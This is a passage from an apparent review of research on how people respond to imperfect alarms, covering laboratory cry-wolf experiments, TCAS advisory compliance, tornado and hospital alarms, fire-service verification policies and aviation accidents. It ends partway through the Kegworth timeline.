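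In the first experiment, 56 participants could only send a container for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. By the second of two blocks of 100 containers, the 10% group was answering about 16% of its alarms, and the 70% and 90% groups were answering nearly all of theirs. By then, 35 of the 56 participants were either answering or ignoring at least nine alarms in ten, although the group averages look like matching.

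Behaviour varied most among the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored nearly every alarm, three answered nearly every alarm, and sixteen answered some. Those who answered some tended to answer more than matching would predict: 20% when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true, and 66% when half were true. The 47% figure comes from only five people and could be due to chance. Manzey and colleagues think these people were reluctant to simply ignore alarms. An employer's operators would therefore treat the same alarm in three different ways, even with the same information, monitor and payoffs.

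### When people can check

The other three experiments let participants check an alarm before deciding. In the second, a check took about eight seconds, always gave the right answer, and kept the participant from ordering chemicals. The third added another reading to the check, lengthening it to about 14 seconds. The fourth kept the shorter check but gave participants an extra task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order.

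| Experiment | Participants | Check | Other tasks | Usual response, 10% of alarms true | Usual response, 70% true | Usual response, 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | 1 | Ignore | Comply | Comply |
| 2 | 80 | 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Comply |
| 3 | 60 | 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Comply |
| 4 | 60 | 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Comply | Comply |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment. Nobody in the 10% group ignored nearly all the alarms, although nine checks in ten found nothing wrong. This group had the least reliable alarms but made the most accurate decisions about them, responding correctly to 98%, compared with 87% for the 90% group. The 90% group did worse because it complied with many alarms without checking them, and some of those were false.

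Checking did not peak when half the alarms were true, contrary to what Manzey and colleagues had expected. Participants accepted a 10% risk of being wrong when they complied with an alarm but not when they ignored one, even though either mistake lost them two points. They may have carried over a belief from outside the laboratory that missing a fault in a chemical plant is worse than reworking a good container. Or they may have felt that a mistake was more excusable if they had followed the monitor than if they had overruled it.

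Checking reduced the number of orders participants placed. Those in the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less placed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The 10% group probably lost more points by checking than it gained. In a block of 100 containers, that group got about 42 alarms, of which 4 were true. Ignoring all of them would have given 38 right decisions, and checking gave about 41. The three extra right decisions earned 12 points, but if this group lost about the average number of orders, 14, it gave up 21 points. In a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a wasted check, checking alarms that are mostly false would be sensible.

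Making the check longer had surprisingly little effect. Participants in the third experiment checked somewhat less than those in the second, but in much the same pattern. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

The results agree with Bliss's 2003 review of his own earlier studies, in which between 50% and 75% of alarms were true. According to Manzey and colleagues, the review found that at most 12% of participants went to an extreme when they could check alarms, but up to 52% did when they couldn't.

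### What workload does to checking

Adding a task changed behaviour more than lengthening the check did. In the fourth experiment, the 10% group went back to ignoring most of its alarms, and three of its twelve members ignored more than 90%. The 70% group complied with most of its alarms without checking them. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% of alarms were true.

Other experiments on workload appear to conflict. Manzey and colleagues cite one by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which busier people ignored more alarms, and two others in which busier people complied more with aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time. The fourth experiment suggests that busy people stop checking and rely on the monitor's track record, which would explain why they ignore a bad monitor more often but comply more with a fairly good one.

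This is a problem for verify-first rules because the emergencies in which a check matters most are often those in which operators are busiest, as at Three Mile Island. Such rules need either someone with time to check or a default response for when nobody has time.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a monitor's alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming safety while the alarm is silent. He argues that the two are largely independent, and that false alarms should reduce compliance while misses should reduce reliance.

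If he is right, when a designer accepts more false alarms to get fewer misses, operators will answer alarms more slowly but can safely leave the monitor alone between them. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this idea in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two undergraduates performed a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them watch a second system for failures. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. People who had seen many false alarms apparently concluded that the aid worked poorly, and began to monitor the system themselves even when the aid was silent.

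Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, the groups whose alarms were true 10%, 30% and 50% of the time all trusted the green light almost completely. But the test was weak, because the experimenters changed only the share of bad containers. As that share rose, alarms became more reliable and green lights became less reliable. No two groups received different numbers of false alarms but equally reliable green lights. Manzey and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to find such effects.

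However, the participants quickly noticed when green lights became less reliable. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, people went from checking almost none of them to checking about 40%. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, people checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. A monitor is meant to let people attend to something else, and a few misses can undo much of that benefit unless people are too busy to react.

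The results of a study of cockpit traffic alerts contrast with those of Dixon and colleagues. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found that alerting systems prone to misses hurt performance. Setting the system to produce four false alarms for every miss improved both the accuracy of participants' responses and their performance on the other task.

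Part of the difference may lie in how people interpret a false alarm. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, separated collision warnings that drivers could see no reason for from unnecessary warnings that were understandable because the situation looked somewhat hazardous. The first kind reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while the second increased them. When a traffic alert is false, the crew can often see that another aircraft was converging, but they can see no such reason when a gauge flags a healthy system. Counting both as "false alarms" and comparing them with misses may therefore not give an answer that holds for every monitor.

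### The 70% figure

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of about twenty experiments and plotted the benefit of an automated aid against its reliability. According to the fitted line, people did worse with the aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability affected performance more under heavy workload, presumably because busy participants kept depending on poor aids to save effort for their other tasks.

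Later experiments broadly fit the figure but don't confirm it precisely. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to make yes-or-no judgements alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, so the break-even point was somewhere below 85% for these participants, who had only one task to do.

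How the 70% figure applies depends on what "reliability" means. In this literature it usually means the share of all the monitor's judgements, alarms and silences together, that are correct. Bliss and colleagues used the word for the share of alarms that are true, which is the predictive value. The two can be very different, as they were for Finley's tornado forecasts. In the plant experiments, the monitor classified 61% of containers correctly for the group for which 10% of alarms were true, and 76% for the group for which 90% were true. A reader who took 70% as the minimum predictive value for a safety alarm would reject nearly every monitor of a rare danger.

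Even the overall share of correct judgements can depend on the counting method. The FAA reviewed the same literature when it wanted an accuracy standard for a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts. It noted that different methods of analysis could give the tool a very high or very low accuracy.

The 70% figure comes from comparing having an aid with having none, in tasks where a miss and a false alarm usually did similar and trivial harm. It is not a threshold for acting before diagnosis, which can be far lower when delay does much more harm than needless action.

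### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has more than two levels, to show how probable the danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one while six students steered a cursor and watched a set of numbers. Over thousands of trials, the extra levels helped only when the steering was difficult.

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) tested 60 students who ran a simplified process while responding to alarms for two kinds of fault. In a two-level alarm system, half of the alarms were true. A three-level system divided the same alarms into "Alarm", which was true 90% of the time, and "Warning", which was true 10% of the time. Students who acknowledged an alarm then saw instrument readings and decided whether the fault was real.

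For the first fault, students with three alarm levels scored 0.92 at telling which alarms deserved attention, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Students with two levels scored 0.47. This large difference is weak evidence about people's judgment, because students saw the readings only after acknowledging the alarm, so those with two levels could only guess. The diagnosis scores are more informative. They were higher with three levels than with two, rising from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second. The second fault's readings could be misleading when both faults occurred together, and the alarm level seems to have helped students when the readings did not.

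It also led them to skip checks, since they tended not to respond to "Warning". If half of all alarms were true, the two labels must have appeared equally often, so a student who ignored every "Warning" would have missed one real fault in ten. Ragsdale and colleagues also found that students who skipped the readings for the first fault didn't know whether it had occurred, which made the second alarm harder to judge.

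Other results are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference paper, people making yes-or-no judgements gained little from an accurate aid. The aid gave its own answer and an estimate of its certainty, and by itself would have been right about 93% of the time if both answers were equally common. People used it far less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgement. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, found similar performance whether the aid gave a plain yes or no or a graded judgement. Presenting the aid's judgement as a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description also made little difference.

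These participants could also see the evidence for themselves, and they seem to have given their own view too much weight. Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms improve decisions significantly when people have no other source of information. A graded alarm may therefore help most where operators can't check the evidence, or can't check it in time. An organisation that installs one still has to decide what operators must do at the lowest alarm level, since they may otherwise treat it as permission to do nothing.

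### Airline pilots in simulators

Unlike students, pilots are experts who already work under an act-first rule. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a flight simulator connected to a simulated air traffic control centre. A controller guided them through busy traffic into Dallas–Fort Worth, and the aircraft carried a full version of TCAS. The experimenters urged the pilots to use their best judgement in resolving traffic events.

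The pilots complied fully with the resolution advisory in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots who did not comply fully were out of compliance for about a tenth of the advisory on average. In a 30-second advisory, that is three seconds, or 75 feet at the usual rate of climb. A few pilots could have flown the wrong way throughout, but most of the failures must have been partial.

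Pritchett and Fleming also tried three remedies. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect. Letting the autopilot fly the advisory increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme had a limited benefit. The eighteen pilots who took it began to comply sooner than the sixteen who had only the standard training, but the share of the advisory during which they complied did not change significantly.

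The training helped more when TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions, as they did to the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that compliance in these conflicts increased after pilots had practised them. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues found in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* (2013) that trained pilots also overreacted less, an improvement that would be missed by measuring compliance alone.

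Conflicting instructions from controllers also explain much of pilots' resistance to automation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions. Afterwards, some pilots had trouble remembering their earlier autopilot settings or the speed or altitude the controller had asked for. A response rule should therefore also cover how to return to normal after a protective action.

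An earlier study, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), helps to explain why pilots depart from an advisory. In a simulation, airline pilots were landing alongside another aircraft that strayed towards them. TCAS commanded a climb or descent, but in 40% of cases the pilots did not reach the commanded vertical speed, and near-collisions were more common in those cases. These pilots turned away from the intruder more often than those who complied, perhaps believing that a turn was enough. More detailed traffic displays reduced compliance, perhaps because pilots who could see more of the situation felt more confident in their own solution. Those pilots also had more near misses.

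Pritchett and Hansman then asked nineteen people, two of them airline pilots, to watch a traffic display with no alarm and press a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying. They tended to press it when the aircraft was about 1,350 feet to the side, however fast it was approaching, which is a simpler test than the alarm used. When the aircraft was approaching fast, 42% of their reactions came too late for any of six escape manoeuvres to work. This is some of the most direct experimental support for acting before diagnosing, although most of the participants weren't professional pilots and runways so close together leave unusually little time.

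### How far the results apply elsewhere

Almost all these experiments make the danger far more common than it is in real life. In the plant simulation, the share of bad containers ranged from about 5% to 82%, and a container arrived about every ten seconds. Someone whose monitor sounds once every ten days would take about 14 months to receive the 42 alarms that the 10% group got in one block. In that time, the operator could forget the procedure or change jobs, and the monitor might change too.

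The participants also knew how good their alarms were. Before the main task, those in the plant experiments practised on 100 containers, heard a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the monitor's true record. Their own estimates had usually been close to it. The experiments therefore show how people use a predictive value they know. Operators who seldom find out whether an alarm was true lack this feedback. They might overestimate or underestimate the predictive value for years, and the experiments can't show which.

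Students in the laboratory lost a few points for mistakes, worth at most a few euros over a session. People might check or obey alarms more often if someone could die, or less often if a needless shutdown would annoy a manager. The laboratory had no equivalent of either. The check in the plant experiments never gave a wrong answer, which makes verifying look better than it would with a faulty gauge. The categories are also too coarse to show changes over time. A participant who obeyed every alarm in the first half of a block and none in the second would count as having a mixed strategy, even though they had switched from one strategy to the other.

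None of the experiments described here asked people to review alerts about an AI system's output or an AI agent's actions. The closest case is probably the plant operator who can check alarms but has other work to do. That operator could tell within seconds from a heat image of a container whether an alarm was real, whereas a reviewer may have to read a long record of an agent's actions and still be unsure.

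When operators can't check alarms and a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving them "clear and binding orders" to respond to every alarm, whatever its predictive value. They mention TCAS as an example. Their first experiment partly supports this recommendation by showing that, without such orders, many people ignore alarms that are true half the time. It doesn't show that an order would change their behaviour, because no group received one. Decision theory also doesn't justify responding regardless of predictive value unless needless action does very little harm.

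## Records of alarms in service

Records of alarms in service come from pilots, controllers and nurses who face real dangers at their natural frequency, unlike participants in the laboratory experiments. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is harder to tell why people responded as they did.

### How often pilots follow collision advisories

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to ground radar stations. For EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these reports in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* to study 12 months of traffic over the busiest part of Europe. They found 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. They kept the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds. Of these, 144 only told the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the radar reports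 did not include those speeds, so they could judge compliance only for the other 1,032.

The international federations of pilots and controllers cited the study in a joint statement, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* According to the statement, pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. Both figures come from only one of the study's two methods, and the 34% figure is misleading.

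Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the required speed. Method B also uses the vertical speed before the advisory. It allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, then a normal rate of acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A (1,032 advisories) | Method B (894 advisories) |
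|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The difference comes mostly from advisories to level off, which made up 315 of the 348 "opposite" responses under Method A. TCAS typically issues these to an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute reacts after 5 seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate, about 480 feet a minute every second, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute 8 seconds after the advisory. Method A can count this pilot as having flown the wrong way, even though this is the response TCAS is designed for. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" cases were late or gradual responses of this sort.

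The two methods did not cover quite the same advisories, but this explains little of the gap. The study breaks down the Method B results for 1,029 advisories by country of registration, and adding up the country figures gives the same percentages. The radar updated every 4 seconds, so the analysts could be wrong about when an advisory began by up to 4 seconds, half of the 8-second window.

Compliance was still poor by the more generous method. Pilots followed 30% of advisories to climb and 34% of advisories to descend, although many others responded weakly. Compliance was worst among pilots who had been flying level. Of 38 told to climb or descend, 2 followed the advisory and 24 showed no measurable response. The sample is small, but most people thinking of a collision alarm would picture an aircraft cruising level that suddenly has to climb.

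Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with advisories at high altitude as well as at low altitude, but did not investigate the reasons. A common explanation for poor compliance is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge that it is safe. If so, they should ignore advisories mostly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly.

### Advisories that nobody needed

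Olszta and Olson's *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2011) examines 36,689 advisories from 2008 and 2009 in the airspace around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California. About 66% arose between aircraft that passed 500 feet apart vertically and another 7% between aircraft that passed 1,000 feet apart, both of which are normal and legal distances.

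The 500-foot cases arise because aircraft in the United States can obey every rule and still pass close enough to set off TCAS. Aircraft flying on instruments usually cruise at whole thousands of feet, while those flying by sight cruise 500 feet higher or lower. TCAS issues an advisory if it predicts a vertical gap of less than 600 feet, and the threshold is larger at higher altitudes. The 1,000-foot cases arise when an aircraft approaches its assigned height quickly.

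Whether these advisories were a nuisance depends on the definition. ICAO calls an advisory "unnecessary" if the equipment worked as specified but there was no risk of collision, and most of the 73% would probably qualify. But ICAO's technical standard sets a vertical limit of 750 feet for advisories above 10,000 feet, so an advisory there for two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically would be justified if they were also close enough horizontally.

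Olszta and Olson defend most of these advisories because they required little of the crew. About 85% required the crew only to keep to its present path or reduce its rate of climb or descent, which a crew about to level off would do anyway. Such an advisory also prepares the crew in case the other aircraft suddenly turns towards it. The remaining 15%, about 11% of all the advisories in the study, required a climb or descent. Some of those were appropriate because one of the aircraft was manoeuvring towards the other.

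Even so, crews who receive advisories that require little action may come to take advisories in general less seriously. The 1,000-foot cases clustered at particular points on the arrival and departure routes at Los Angeles and Dallas–Fort Worth, so crews who often fly those routes may get the same unnecessary advisory repeatedly. Pilots can prevent many of these advisories by slowing their climb or descent before they level off. In their joint statement, the two federations ask crews to keep to 1,500 feet a minute or less over the last 1,000 feet.

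### Which advisories pilots ignore

In a later Lincoln Laboratory study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) found that compliance depends heavily on the manoeuvre advised. They analysed 80,955 US encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This is a lenient test, since the advised rate is 1,500 feet a minute.

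Pilots responded to the TCAS advisory in 56% of encounters. They responded in only 29% when following the advisory would have reversed the aircraft's climb or descent, compared with about 71% otherwise. The rate fell to 7% when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. Almost all the advisories in that group were instructions to climb during a descent, which would have meant abandoning the landing. TCAS often alerts unnecessarily on parallel approaches, and the crew can often see the other aircraft.

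These pilots may often have been right. Londner and Moss point out that ignoring an advisory isn't necessarily dangerous, because so many advisories arise between safely separated aircraft.

But the average response rate can be much higher than the rate in dangerous encounters. Suppose half of all encounters are harmless and pilots respond to 90% of them, while the other half are dangerous and pilots respond to 40%. The average is 65%, and a safety analyst who applied it to the dangerous encounters would assume that pilots ignore 35% of those advisories instead of 60%. Londner and Moss found a smaller effect of this kind when they simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. Their estimate of collision risk was lower when they gave every climb or descend advisory the same average chance of a response than when they gave each encounter its own. More than half of the risk came from encounters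 in which pilots were less likely than average to respond.

### Controllers and tornado warnings

Two studies that looked directly for the cry-wolf effect in service reached opposite results. Air traffic controllers have their own alarm, separate from TCAS, which warns them when two aircraft on their radar screens may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, checked 495 of these alerts from US control centres against recorded flight tracks. They judged 45% to be false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

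Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or answered more slowly. In many cases, they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens, Rice and colleagues concluded that false alerts did not produce a cry-wolf effect at these centres.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They measured the share of recent warnings in each area that no tornado had followed, and adjusted for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

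One likely reason for the difference is that controllers can check whether an alert is real. Their screens show both aircraft, which they are already tracking as part of their job, so an alert usually concerns something they have seen. A family at home at night may have no safe way to find out whether a tornado is coming. In the plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once people could check alarms.

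The conflict alerts were also more reliable. Between 42% and 72% of them were true, depending on the centre, compared with about a quarter of US tornado warnings. Both results are consistent with Getty and colleagues' experiment, in which people responded much more slowly only when about a quarter of warnings were true.

The studies also measured different things. Wickens, Rice and colleagues could see what controllers did after each alert. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so they had to infer that false alarms had discouraged people from doing so. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be hard to escape, for example because they form quickly or strike at night. Statistical adjustment can remove such influences only if analysts have measured them well.

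Surveys that ask people what they did have not settled whether false alarms discourage them from responding to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. In both studies, people's beliefs about how often warnings were false had little relation to their own county's record. If false alarms do discourage people, they may do so even when people don't know how many there have been.

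Even if the effect is real, forecasters may not be able to save lives by issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties by about the same amount. A stricter standard for issuing warnings would reduce false alarms but also give people less notice, and the two effects would roughly cancel out.

### Smoke warnings from cargo holds

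Airline crews act on a cargo-smoke warning before diagnosing the cause, although it is far less reliable than any of the alarms above. In an FAA technical note on cargo smoke alarms in US-registered aircraft, Blake (2000) found about 200 false warnings for every verified case of smoke or fire in the late 1990s, a predictive value of about 0.5%.

Detectors in a cargo hold can mistake dust, condensation or insecticide spray for smoke. US certification rules require a warning within one minute of a fire starting, which limits how far designers can reduce the detectors' sensitivity. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes very low alarm thresholds as common in safety-related work, because designers want to avoid missing critical events.

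The crew usually can't enter the hold in flight. They cut off its ventilation, release fire-suppressing gas, and divert to the nearest suitable airport, where firefighters can look inside. If a diversion costs $50,000, the 200 false warnings for each real one cost $10 million. Suppose only one real case in ten would destroy the aircraft if the crew ignored it. The airline would pay for about 2,000 needless diversions, or $100 million, to save one aircraft. That would be too much to spend on saving an empty freighter worth $50 million, but it would be worth spending to save an airliner carrying 150 people.

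This reasoning covers only money and leaves out the injuries that passengers can suffer in an evacuation after landing. The ratio of 200 to 1 also depends on which events airlines reported, and is more than 25 years old. But the true ratio would have to be very different for ignoring the warning to make sense for an airliner's crew.

### Hospital monitors

Nurses can check an alarm by walking to the bed, but they may have several other patients. The intensive-care study by Drew and colleagues showed how many alarms are false, but not how nurses respond to them. Bonafide and colleagues used video to study those responses.

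*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015) reports on 210 hours of recordings of 36 nurses. Of the alarms about patients' condition, about 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses who had been exposed to more of these unneeded alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next alarm. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but a nurse with many alarms is also likely to have sicker patients and more to do, which could also slow the response.

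A larger study by the same group, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), suggests that nurses are selective about which alarms they answer quickly. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50, about 1 in 235, needed action. Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond, but only 1.2 minutes if the alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They also responded about twice as fast if the same patient had already had an alarm that required treatment. Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift, possibly because the nurses were tired. Their estimates of how reliable the alarms were don't easily explain this increase.

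Ignored alarms can kill. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably much higher. The number of alarms that sounded is also unknown, so these figures can't show how often a slow response does harm.

Hospitals can remove many alarms without changing monitor technology. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center. Staff widened some alarm limits, abolished a class of warnings that stopped by themselves, and upgraded the important ones to alarms that a nurse had to attend to in person. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, a drop of 89%, and staff identified no harm from missed events. But a six-week trial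 on one ward could easily miss a rare harm.

False alarms may also reduce the benefit of AI monitors in medicine. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covers about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for growths in the bowel, some with the help of AI. Both AI systems flagged every growth when the software was tested alone, but only the one with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6%, significantly improved detection compared with doctors working unaided. This is limited evidence, because a significant result for one system and not for the other doesn't establish that the two differ. The systems may also have differed in other ways, such as how they displayed an alert.

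### Fire services that wait for confirmation

Some British fire services that used to respond to alarms immediately now verify them first. Services in England attend about 600,000 incidents a year, and roughly two in five are false fire alarms. Many of these come from automatic systems in shops, offices and factories. London Fire Brigade said that fewer than 1% of the automatic alarms it attended in non-residential buildings were caused by fires.

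In July 2023, the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service stopped automatically sending crews to these alarms in most workplaces. Its call handlers now ask whether there is a fire or a sign of one, such as smoke or a burning smell, and send a crew if there is. London Fire Brigade adopted a similar policy in October 2024, which applies only between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Several other English services already had their own versions.

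The exemptions depend on how much harm a delay is likely to cause. Both services still respond at once to alarms in places where people sleep, such as homes, hospitals, care homes and hotels. London also exempts schools, heritage buildings and critical infrastructure. Its policy applies only during the day because at night there may be nobody in an office to check the alarm.

Occupants still leave the building when the alarm sounds, and only the fire engine waits for confirmation. The two rules can differ because evacuating an office takes a few minutes, whereas sending an engine leaves fewer crews for other emergencies and puts other road users at some risk. If 1 in 100 alarms is a fire, sending an engine at once is worthwhile only if waiting for confirmation during a real fire does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless journey.

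The harm from waiting depends on how fast the fire grows. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output grows with the square of the time since it started. Suppose the alarm sounds 2 minutes after ignition and the engine takes 5 minutes to arrive. A 3-minute check before calling delays the crew's arrival from 7 minutes after ignition to 10, when the fire is about twice as intense (10² / 7² ≈ 2.04). If someone sees flames 30 seconds into the check and calls immediately, the fire is only about 15% more intense when the crew arrives than it would have been without the check. The policy therefore works best in a busy, staffed building.

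Attendances at false alarms in Scotland fell after the change. A rule against attending produces that fall almost automatically, so the fall shows that the policy freed crews' time but not that it was safe. An evaluator judging safety would need to know how much later crews reached real fires in the affected buildings and how much more damage those fires did. Serious fires in such buildings are so rare that a single service might need years of data to detect even a large increase in damage.

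Critics of these policies point out that an early fire may be hidden from staff in a roof space or a locked store. An employee who goes to look may walk into smoke without training or protective equipment. A business that sends everyone outside, as it should, may have nobody left to confirm the alarm. Supporters reply that the employer is already responsible for fire safety and can reduce false alarms at source, for example by replacing badly placed detectors. A free response from the fire service gives employers less reason to do so.

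These objections would matter less if failing to get an answer counted as a reason to send a crew. Callers can confirm they see smoke, but they can rarely rule out a fire they can't see. A policy that treats "nobody knows" as "no fire" will avoid more journeys, including more that were needed.

### Gaps in the records

The new fire policies also change the statistics that people would use to assess them. Crews record whether there was a fire when they attend an alarm, but nobody may record whether an unattended alarm came from steam or from a small fire that an employee put out. The share of attended alarms that are false may then fall even if the detectors don't improve.

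A crew's response can also hide the danger that prompted the alarm. Olszta and Olson classified advisories by how far apart the aircraft were when they passed, after the crews had had time to act. If an aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet from another, its crew may have been about to do so anyway, or may have done so only because of the advisory. The tracks look the same in both cases, so Olszta and Olson may have counted some useful advisories as unnecessary. This matters less for the largest group, pairs of aircraft already flying level 500 feet apart, because most of those crews received no instruction to change course.

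Alarm records do not cover periods when the monitor was switched off. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days and found that 1.4% had no working TCAS. Another 0.6% had it set to give only traffic advisories, probably by mistake in most cases. Crews on these flights could not receive a resolution advisory, so they would not appear in the compliance figures, however dangerous their encounters were.

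Comparing outcomes can make the wrong response look better. For advisories to stop climbing, aircraft whose pilots responded in the "opposite" direction under Method A passed an average of 872 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 615 feet for those whose pilots complied. Most of the "opposite" group were probably levelling off late at their assigned height, as they would have done without TCAS. For advisories to descend, the averages were 60 feet for opposite responses and 407 feet for correct ones, as expected if compliance helps, but there were only two aircraft in the first group and four in the second.

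Fire services could produce better evidence than any of these comparisons. If several services planning to adopt a verify-first rule introduced it in different districts at randomly chosen times, analysts could compare fires in districts with and without the rule during the same months. Someone would also need to inspect a random sample of the alarms that crews did not attend.

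## Accident investigations: disbelieved alarms and harmful responses

Service records show how often people act on alarms. An accident investigation covers only one event, but investigators can often establish to the second what information the people or machines had and how they responded.

### Helios Airways flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with 115 passengers and six crew. The cabin pressure switch was set to manual instead of automatic, so the cabin air grew thinner as the aircraft climbed. According to the Greek investigators' report, AAIASB's *Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), the pilots overlooked the switch in three checks. An engineer may have left it on manual after testing the cabin for leaks overnight.

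A horn sounded as the aircraft passed 12,040 feet. The same horn on this model means that the aircraft is not correctly set for take-off if it sounds on the ground, and that the cabin air is too thin if it sounds in flight. A minute and a half later, the captain radioed his company to report a take-off configuration warning and a fault in the equipment cooling. During the conversation, the passengers' oxygen masks dropped.

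The engineer who took the call told police five days later that he had asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation was on automatic. The captain had replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were. AAIASB's summary of the engineer's earlier written statement doesn't mention his question about pressurisation.

The captain's last transmission ended 7 minutes and 43 seconds after the horn began, when the aircraft was at 28,900 feet. Lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out. It crashed almost three hours after the first warning, killing all 121 people aboard.

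The usual rule for a cabin-altitude warning is to put on masks first, which would have done no harm whatever the horn meant. But the pilots had to recognise the warning before they could follow the rule, so it still depended on a diagnosis. A rule to put on masks whenever that horn sounds in flight would not have required a diagnosis. US regulators later issued improved procedures for interpreting both warnings that use the horn.

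### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing out of London towards Belfast with 126 people on board when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning, but no warning light or alarm came on. Trimble (1990), the official investigator, reconstructed what followed in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*.

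| Time after the vibration began | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | The first officer has begun to say "left", then said "right". The captain tells him to throttle that engine back |
| 43 seconds | The captain orders the right engine shut down, then decides to wait |
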